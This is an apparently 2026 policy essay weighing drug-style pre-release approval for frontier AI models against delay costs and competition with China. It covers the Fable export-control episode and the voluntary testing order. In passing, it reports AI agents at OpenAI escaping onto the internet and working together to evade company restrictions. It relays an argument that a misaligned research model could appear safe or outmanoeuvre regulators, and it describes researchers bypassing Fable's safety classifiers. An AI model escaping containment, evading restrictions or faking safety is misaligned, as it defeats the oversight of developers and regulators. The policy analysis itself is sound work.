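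In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, worked the idea out in more detail in *Safe before sale*. The report draws on interviews with 20 experts, but mainly on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the riskiest group. It finds that general-purpose models are at least as complex as those devices and more novel, with potentially as severe risks.

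The institute wanted a regulator to approve each of these models before it reached the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would also have to notify the regulator before starting large training runs and pay for outside auditors to check their evidence. After release, they would have to report accidents and near misses, and restrict or retire a model that caused harm. The institute wanted the main check to be on the model because a flaw in it can spread to thousands of products built on it, whereas AI Now later preferred to check finished applications. Existing agencies would separately approve risky uses in their own fields, such as medicine.

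The Ada Lovelace Institute thought an AI regulator should have at least as much money as regulators in other fields where safety is critical, such as Britain's nuclear regulator, which has about 700 staff and £90 million a year. The institute also warned that high approval costs could favour the largest developers, and that a regulator with too few experts of its own might come to rely on the industry.

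After the release of GPT-4, the Financial Times published a narrower proposal, *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*. It concedes that the FDA is a "blunt metaphor" but argues that governments should require safety tests for the largest models. Mandatory testing would be only half of approval regulation, which also requires a regulator with the power to block a model's release.

In 2024 Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest argument from the history of drugs. The institute had organised the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* tells the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market. Kelsey had been in the job for less than a month when the application arrived. She held out even though the drug was already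 on sale in dozens of countries and its American licensee made dozens of visits to press for approval.

Javorsky also describes a failure of FDA scrutiny, the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. In 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether a study supported the drug's effectiveness. None of the 11 voting members said yes, but the agency approved the drug the following year. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked too closely with the manufacturer. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from a few rich companies, which also employ many of the people who understand the technology.

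On 2 June 2026, Marcus wrote in *When dreams for AI sanity come true* that Trump's order was "very much along" the lines of his first suggestion to Kennedy. He took no credit for the order but found it "thrilling to see a dream come true". His enthusiasm is understandable, given that the same administration had thrown out Biden's testing rules, but the order only partly matched his suggestion. Marcus had asked for checks on models with large commercial impact, while the order concerned models with advanced cyber capabilities. More importantly, developers could decline the review, and the White House insisted that it was not licensing.

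### Early release and irreversible harm

Sanders, Marcus and Javorsky want quite different things, but the best argument for each position is the same. Releasing a powerful model may cause severe, irreversible harm, and the company that decides on the release gains from going early while others bear much of the risk.

Javorsky illustrates the point about incentives with the drug market before the FDA had power over it. Testing cost money, so careful companies were at a disadvantage against careless ones until the law made every company test. She also says that new drugs must be at least as good as existing treatments, which the law does not require. Her argument holds without that claim, as long as the rule applies to all competitors, so that no developer loses customers by spending another month on tests.

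Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $100 million but carry a 1 percent chance of attacks that cost other people $20 billion. The expected damage would be $200 million, so society would do better to wait unless users gained more than $100 million from the extra month. But if the developer expected to pay for only a quarter of any damage, it would weigh $100 million in earnings against an expected cost of $50 million and release the model.

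Making the developer liable for the full damage would also correct this, without a regulator deciding on releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted clearer liability rules partly for that reason. But liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has and no payment can undo a death. It also does not help when investigators cannot trace an attack to a particular model. A check before release has the clearest advantage in these cases.

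Developers sometimes resist the incentive to release early, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. But people whose systems were at risk had no say in that decision, and a rival with less money or fewer scruples might have released the model.

On irreversible harm, Javorsky asks how anyone could "recall bytes when something goes wrong". The answer depends on how the developer releases the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can later retrieve every copy. If customers use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June. That is faster than recalling a drug, because pills may stay in bathroom cabinets for years. Switching off the model would not undo past attacks, but it would prevent further ones. The case for approval is therefore considerably stronger for a model with published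 weights than for the same model kept on the developer's servers.

Both parts of the argument support a legal ban on releasing a dangerous model without approval, since a penalty afterwards may come too late. They also support requiring tests and placing the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and has the most to gain from playing down a danger. But the law would have to name a specific danger, because requiring a developer to prove that a model is safe in general would amount to banning it.

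The argument applies only to the few models that could do great damage to people who never agreed to the risk, so it does not justify Sanders's March bill, which would require review of every AI product. It also gives no reason to copy the FDA's test of effectiveness. A useless cancer drug may keep a patient from a treatment that works, but customers disappointed by a useless chatbot can stop paying for it.

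The case for drug-style approval may also call for an earlier check than the one Hassett described. The escapes that Sen. Bernie Sanders listed in August appear to have happened while companies were testing or using models themselves, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them. His office's announcement describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The closest equivalent in drug law is the FDA's check before the first human trial. For AI, that would mean inspecting how a developer contains a model before it trains or runs one, which would intrude much more on a company's work than a test just before launch.

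## The case against: delay, cost and competition with China

Zvi Mowshowitz opposed drug-style approval, although he takes the dangers of AI as seriously as many of the policy's supporters do. In his newsletter of 7 May, the day after Hassett's interview, he called the FDA parallel the "actual worst option" unless the aim was to strangle or pause American AI without matching action by China.

Two days earlier, in response to the New York Times report, he had been much more open to government review. He wrote that a power to block releases could be good, and perhaps already necessary, if it covered only the leading companies' largest models and followed formal procedures that officials could not easily abuse. He expected the White House to improvise instead. He thought even a good system would slow the spread of useful tools, let well-connected companies get them first, and give foreign customers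 more reason to avoid American models. European officials, for example, wanted Anthropic to give important European firms access to Mythos, and the White House was obstructing this.

Together, the two posts object to an FDA-style review and to the United States adopting one on its own, but not to all pre-release review. Other critics explained in more detail what they thought was wrong with the FDA.

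### Deaths from delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the technology policy newsletter Out of Control, replied directly to Hassett. It argues that the FDA is too cautious because of how people assign blame. The public blames officials when a drug they approved injures patients, but hardly anyone connects the agency to the deaths of patients who were waiting for a good drug to be approved. The essay calls these patients an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study even when the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents.

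Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, applied the same argument to AI in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He feared that officials would reject a model that could save patients' lives because they suspected it might sometimes give bad information. He thought they might also block models that give professional advice, to avoid upsetting licensing boards.

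The essay's main example is propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure and heart disease. According to the essay, the FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure or angina (chest pain caused by heart disease) until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to propranolol and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, as well as estimates that FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands of deaths per decade.

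It does not name the experts or explain how they reached these numbers. Such an estimate depends on how many patients would have taken the drug earlier and how much more it would have helped them than their existing treatment. Once propranolol was on sale, American doctors could prescribe it off-label for high blood pressure, so the wait until 1978 did not mean ten years without the drug. The first three years are the clearer case of harmful delay.

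A fair count would also subtract the deaths and injuries that caution prevented. The FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide caused the kind of delay these critics complain about, and she spared many American families by doing so. Fast approval can also do harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a priority review. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and by then millions of Americans had taken it. If a regulator skipped phase 3 trials, the many drugs that now fail them would also reach the market.

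Marchand offers more recent evidence. The FDA approved about as many novel drugs in 2025 as ten years earlier, while the number of drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He takes this as a sign that the agency is moving too slowly. But most drugs fail in trials, before the FDA reviews them, so companies testing more drugs that do not work would produce the same figures.

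The blame argument is still good because the incentive is real, even if nobody has measured its effect well, but it is probably weaker for AI. According to the essay, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 for access to experimental AIDS treatments. The agency later created a faster route to approval, so people can draw attention to the victims of delay. An AI company waiting for permission would find this easier, since it could quickly complain to investors, journalists and the White House.

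The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". But this compares how long a drug takes to develop with how long a model stays in use. Most of a drug's development time goes into laboratory work and trials, whereas cyber evaluations can take days. The useful comparison is between the time needed for a model's required tests and review and the time before a newer model replaces it.

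The essay is more convincing about the breadth of the harm from delay. A late drug harms people with one disease, but a late model could slow work in hospitals, laboratories and software companies at once. Suppose that a new model would bring its users $1 billion a month more in benefits than the previous one, and that a review occasionally prevents an attack that would cost $20 billion. A one-month review would break even if it prevented such an attack for one model in 20, while a ten-month review would have to prevent one for every second model. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that whether a review is worthwhile can depend on how long it takes.

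### Thirty days, ninety days and ten months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It released at least five numbered versions in between (5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6), so the average interval was at most 65 days. Anthropic kept a similar pace in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out 55 days after Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.5 came out 56 days after that, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI.

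The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also covers AI risk. The table compares three review lengths with this lead and with the 65-day interval. It also includes leads of four and eight months, because estimates of the lead differ.

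| Length of review | Release intervals that pass | Lead left, from 6.5 months | Lead left, from 4 months | Lead left, from 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | 5.5 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.5 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 10 months, the FDA's standard goal | 4.7 | None, China 3.5 months ahead | None, China 6 months ahead | None, China 2 months ahead |

The calculation assumes that every day of review delays public release by a day and that Chinese companies face no delay of their own. A 30-day review would then finish before the developer's next model was ready. After a 90-day review, the public would get a model whose successor was already waiting. After a ten-month review, about four newer versions would be waiting, and the best public models would be Chinese. Mowshowitz's verdict looks right for a review as slow as the FDA's, on any of the three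 estimates.

If every American model spent 90 days in review, though, each would come out three months later than it otherwise would. The American lead in publicly released models would shrink by three months in total, not by another three months with each release.

Delays grow if the reviewers fall behind. If one team needs 90 days per model and a developer submits a new one every 65 days, the first model waits 90 days, the second 115 and the sixth 215, because the team has to finish the earlier models first. Several developers would submit models at once, so the real queue could grow much faster. A legal deadline would not help unless Congress also paid for enough reviewers.

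### The lead over China

The most careful published estimate comes from the American government. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The tests covered five fields and included two non-public sets of tasks.

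DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek's model did worse on the tests that the company had not reported itself. The gap was especially wide in hacking, where DeepSeek V4 solved an estimated 32 percent of a set of hard tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent.

Later estimates are mostly a little lower. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills alone. The low figure in the table comes from Epoch AI, which found that since January the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This measures China's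 position only indirectly, but most leading Chinese companies publish their weights.

Some measures make China look much closer. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that compared a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on one benchmark with 83.4 for Anthropic's. A 3 percent difference in scores cannot be converted directly into a lead in months. If the best models all score well on a test, a few points may represent a large difference in ability. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

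David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down, but has written that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

This argument may rule out any delay at all. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a country that always wants a larger lead can use China as a reason to reject every rule. Based on the table, a lead of about six months rules out a ten-month review by the United States alone but leaves room for a 30-day review.

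The table probably also overstates the harm from delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, China's shortage of computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind, and distillation closes roughly half the gap. Chinese companies cannot distill a model that nobody outside its developer can use, so delaying an American release would also delay some of their progress. They could keep distilling older American models in the meantime, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

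If Washington feared losing a month of its lead to safety tests, it could also try to win that time back by tightening China's supply of chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of next year, much of it rented in other countries. Sacks himself pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while at the White House. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that stricter rules on rented chips, together with better defences against distillation, could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

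The June export controls briefly showed what happens when an American model goes offline. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the government acted. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the model offered abilities similar to those of the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the price.

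Z.ai had built its model before the restrictions, but the restrictions gave customers a reason to try it. Customers who lost Fable could also switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were still on sale. An 18-day interruption to one company's best models may reduce that company's business without doing much to shrink the United States' lead.

### What companies use before release

Developers normally use new models themselves before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use before a possible release. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

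If a 90-day review began only after six weeks of internal use, the public would get the model about 19 weeks after the company's staff did. With a ten-month review, the wait would be almost a year. Meanwhile, the company's engineers could use the model to write code and help build its successor. The figures in the table would then apply only to the lead in public products, and the lead inside the laboratories would barely change.

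The China objection is weaker against a rule that covers only public release. The company would lose sales and American businesses would wait longer for better tools, but research could continue, and the government and selected defenders could still use the model.

A rule that restricts release would also miss some of the worst dangers. In the week of Hassett's interview, Helen Toner, then interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. Barriers to release "would do nothing to solve that problem", she said in an article carried by Encode, and would keep independent experts from examining the models for longer. The escapes at OpenAI in July made her argument much stronger.

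METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explained that powerful AI models differ from ordinary products because thieves could steal a model that its developer has never sold, or an employee could misuse it. Testing before release makes more sense when most of the danger comes from customers. Apollo Research notes that the nuclear, aviation, chemical and biological industries have strict rules for handling dangerous products before they reach the market, even if they never do.

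AI Futures Notes extends the argument to a company that lets an AI model do most of its research. If that model has goals its makers did not intend, it could pass them on to the more capable system it helps to build. By the time a regulator tested that system for public release, it might be skilled enough to appear safe or to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Checking the first model before it began its research would leave a chance to prevent this.

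The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless companies also slow development and internal use. It argues that wide access helps society understand what AI can do and keeps a few people from having the best systems to themselves. If a model is close to automating AI research, the post suggests that companies release it publicly before using it for that research, the reverse of current practice.

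According to AI Futures Notes, plausibly the biggest drawback of public release is that rivals can use the model for their own research. The post also accepts that delay probably reduces misuse by people over the following weeks or months. That period mattered most to Hassett, since a few months would let American companies and agencies fix many of their flaws. The post therefore gives a good reason not to rely on release rules to control AI itself, but only a weak reason to oppose a short delay for patching.

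Congress could answer Toner by also requiring approval before internal use. That would make the China objection much stronger, because a long review would delay research as well as sales. A regulator could avoid some of this delay by letting work continue under security rules while it examined the model, much as the FDA allows a drug trial without deciding whether the drug may be sold.

### Smaller developers

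Out of Control also warns that approval would favour the largest companies. They can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports approval, had the same worry.

Waiting could cost a small company far more than the tests, since the computing for a cyber test is cheap. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has no product besides the model under review would use up $15 million during a 90-day review, while OpenAI or Google would keep earning money from their existing models.

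A rule for only the most capable models would spare almost every startup, since very few can afford to train one. But it would apply to a small company just as that company began to compete with the leaders, when a delay might harm it most. Priority for first-time applicants and a published deadline would help. The hardest case is a small developer that publishes its weights, because review could be a heavy burden but the argument for checking models before release is also strongest there.

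Secret procedures add to smaller laboratories' disadvantage, because a large company can ask its contacts in government what the rules mean. In August, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from smaller laboratories that the federal government was keeping its rulebook for reviews private. A public standard would remove at least that advantage for large companies.

### Shorter reviews and talks with China

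In a post of 5 May, Mowshowitz responded to fears about delay by saying that CAISI's tests had not noticeably slowed releases. That is encouraging, but CAISI could not use those tests to block a release. If reviewers could veto a release, they would have more reason to ask for extra evidence and developers would have more reason to dispute the results, so the same tests could take longer.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's voluntary plan would keep the tests short and limit them to a few models. According to the James Madison Institute, companies would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response. This is close to the 30-day review in the table. It might add no delay if the government did its work while the company was still testing the model internally. Anthropic used Mythos internally for six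 weeks before announcing it, which would have been long enough for the review.

The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) favored testing without a veto in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, a response to the same change in policy after Mythos. A report card would show customers and defenders what a model can do, and it would avoid the false sense of security that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute feared government approval would create. It would not stop a developer from releasing a model that got a bad report.

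Critics of formal approval also came to see ad hoc government intervention as worse. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Out of Control warned in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the country might be heading toward "something far worse" than the licensing it had opposed in May. Mowshowitz had made a similar point before Hassett spoke, arguing that a company can plan around a known test and a deadline, even strict ones, but not around a sudden letter.

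The objection to the United States acting alone depends partly on what China does. On 7 May, Mowshowitz saw it as a better sign that the two countries were discussing how to coordinate restrictions on access to models. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading talks on AI and President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on the 24th, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Talks without an agreement would not help an American company if a Chinese rival could still release whatever it liked.

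China may restrict its models for its own reasons, though. Tech Policy Press reports that China already reviews models before deployment and is moving towards keeping its most capable ones closed and available only to approved users. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use those models to attack their networks, just as American officials fear Chinese use of Mythos. If both governments held back their most dangerous models, a short American review would do little to reduce the American lead in publicly released models. But neither country could easily tell what the other's companies and intelligence agencies were doing with unreleased models.

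## What the government did instead

### The cancelled signing

Two weeks after Hassett's interview, the White House had an order ready to sign. On Wednesday 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that it called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

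The leaked draft did not contain the test Hassett had described. Developers could have given the government up to 90 days of access to a powerful new model, but they could also have released it without doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an earlier draft that would have made review compulsory. If those reports are right, Hassett may have been describing an option that the White House later dropped.

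Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. David Sacks had called him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing in practice. Other allies wanted Trump to go further than the draft. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

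Frazier and Rozenshtein thought opponents of the draft order had misjudged what would happen without it. They expected that officials would still want early access to models and would negotiate for it privately, on terms that changed from case to case. Events in June proved them right, although by then Trump had signed an order after all.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the revised version 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) found two notable changes. The revision cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was surprised that Trump had called the draft too burdensome and then signed nearly the same text.

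Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. For example, it told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design a testing system (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

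The agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and others. Görgen's objection to putting an intelligence agency in charge therefore applies to the signed order too. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at attacking computers.

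Ball objected that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also expected the secret rule to be a crude threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because the agencies would fail to agree on anything better. Such a threshold would be easy to apply, but it would measure the size of the training run rather than the model's skill at hacking.

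Section 3 gives responsibility for the benchmark to the three departments, with the NSA and CISA acting for two of them. It does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, although CAISI's parent agency is among those consulted. But in the following months, CAISI did the testing that companies described in public.

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are selected companies and organisations that get the model early to repair their own systems, and the government would help choose them. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as several news reports said. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order does not set how long the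 banks would then have the model before everyone else does.

Thirty days is the maximum, so the government might get only a week. The order also attaches no consequence to the result, so even if officials found the model alarming on day 29, the developer could still give it to the banks on day 30 and sell it to the public afterwards. Ball asked what the intelligence agencies could do in a month to make a model safer. They could probably do very little, but they could use the time to find and patch flaws in the systems the model might attack, which is the purpose of most of the order.

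Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute welcomed the shorter period but noted that the NSA has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and that officials have none for giving their views on trusted partners after the 30 days. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore wait much longer than a month.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an official could not cite section 3 as the legal basis for telling a developer to wait for permission. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the clause as an addition to the signed version, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted the same words from the draft a week earlier.

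The clause protects developers less than it appears to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, while section 5 preserves every power Congress has already given federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue an agency simply for ignoring section 3(c).

On the day of the signing, Sacks acknowledged the worry that the system "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" and replied that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause only withholds authority, so "forbids" is a little strong, but Sacks was right that the order created no approval system. He called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if the government's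 review overlaps with the company's own testing.

Sacks also said that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". The order contains no such exemption. Whether it covers a model depends on the classified threshold, which an incremental version might still exceed.

Bernie Sanders called it "good news" that Trump had acknowledged the threat, but complained that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the NSA's role in testing. He also said he would watch for attempts to use the partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan reasons, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

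### Fable goes offline

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards and limited Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not have followed the voluntary framework because the agencies had not yet designed it, but the company says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

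Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of those safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. The government heard about their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting foreigners' access. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

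Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Mayer Brown explains that he relied on two provisions of export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

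Members of Congress soon asked, in a letter dated 18 June, whether Commerce had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the first provision requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). No other agency had reviewed the decision.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Nobody had shown it a bypass that led to actual harm. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Ball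 understood that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down and imposed the controls when it did not, though he stressed that outsiders knew little.

Anthropic later supported its case with tests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the one demonstration of an attack.

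The company attributes the episode to how it sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still can't obtain anything dangerous. In its view, the Amazon researchers got through only requests within this safety margin. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But officials who heard on a Friday that someone had got past the safeguards could not know how much further the method would go. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easier to defend than an open-ended ban without a stated reason.

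Sacks soon suggested that the ban might be short. He wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release" (InfoQ, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

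Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the government's own testers saw little wrong with the product that Commerce had forced off the market.

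At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and to send technical staff to help with the tests. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on added ability. An agreed scale would have helped in June, although the companies writing it would be deciding how to rate faults in their own products.

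In drug terms, this was a recall, because Fable had been on sale for three days. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA much weaker after it approves a drug than before. The government's position on AI in June was almost the reverse, because it had no power to make Anthropic delay the launch but could remove the product in an evening.

### The wait for GPT-5.6

Before Fable was back, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

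Officials cited security concerns. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), they thought a gradual release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model. They did not rely on a statute. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had said the new system would not cover models with incremental version numbers, and GPT-5.6 was an incremental step from GPT-5.5. A version number is a poor guide to a model's hacking ability, so his assurance was of limited use to developers.

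OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on who chose them. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, whereas OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend networks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

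CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone on Thursday. The limited preview had lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

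The official was right about the law, since nobody had cited a rule that would have made a launch on 27 June illegal. But OpenAI held the model back until the government's tests were over, even though it had said publicly that it preferred not to stagger the release. When it made that choice, its main rival's best public model was offline under an order that Commerce had issued without warning.

### Three readings of the voluntary system

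Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted something like this in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. He called the order a licensing requirement in all but name and expected every company with a relevant model to take part "if you know what is good for you". But he preferred 30 days to 90, and said 90 days was longer than an entire product cycle.

GPT-5.6 fits his prediction well, because a company that disliked the process went along with it though no law required it to. Fable is weaker evidence, because the voluntary framework did not exist at the time and Anthropic says it had tested the model with the government before release. The episode shows that officials can punish a release they regret, but not whether taking part in the framework would have protected the developer. That uncertainty gives developers a reason to seek explicit approval, which the order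 does not call for.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the system with drug regulation on 17 July, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI, which he expects to become politicised and to favour companies with influence. But he argues that the FDA at least follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and works within limits set by Congress. A statutory system would also have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He writes that the White House had held back models and then let them out again without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous or, later, safe enough.

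Londoño overstates this a little, because Anthropic had by then published its account of the bypass and the new classifier. A developer reading that account in July could learn what had gone wrong with Fable, but not how serious a bypass had to be before Commerce would act or how reliable a repair had to be before it would relent, which a standard should specify. Londoño also says that companies which refuse the tests will "likely face retaliatory action". The Fable case does not quite support that, because Anthropic had cooperated earlier, and his complaint about missing standards is the stronger part of the argument.

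Commerce could have addressed part of this complaint under export law. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control that applies to every developer. This would still be a weak legal basis for restricting access over the internet, but companies would know which features the control covered.

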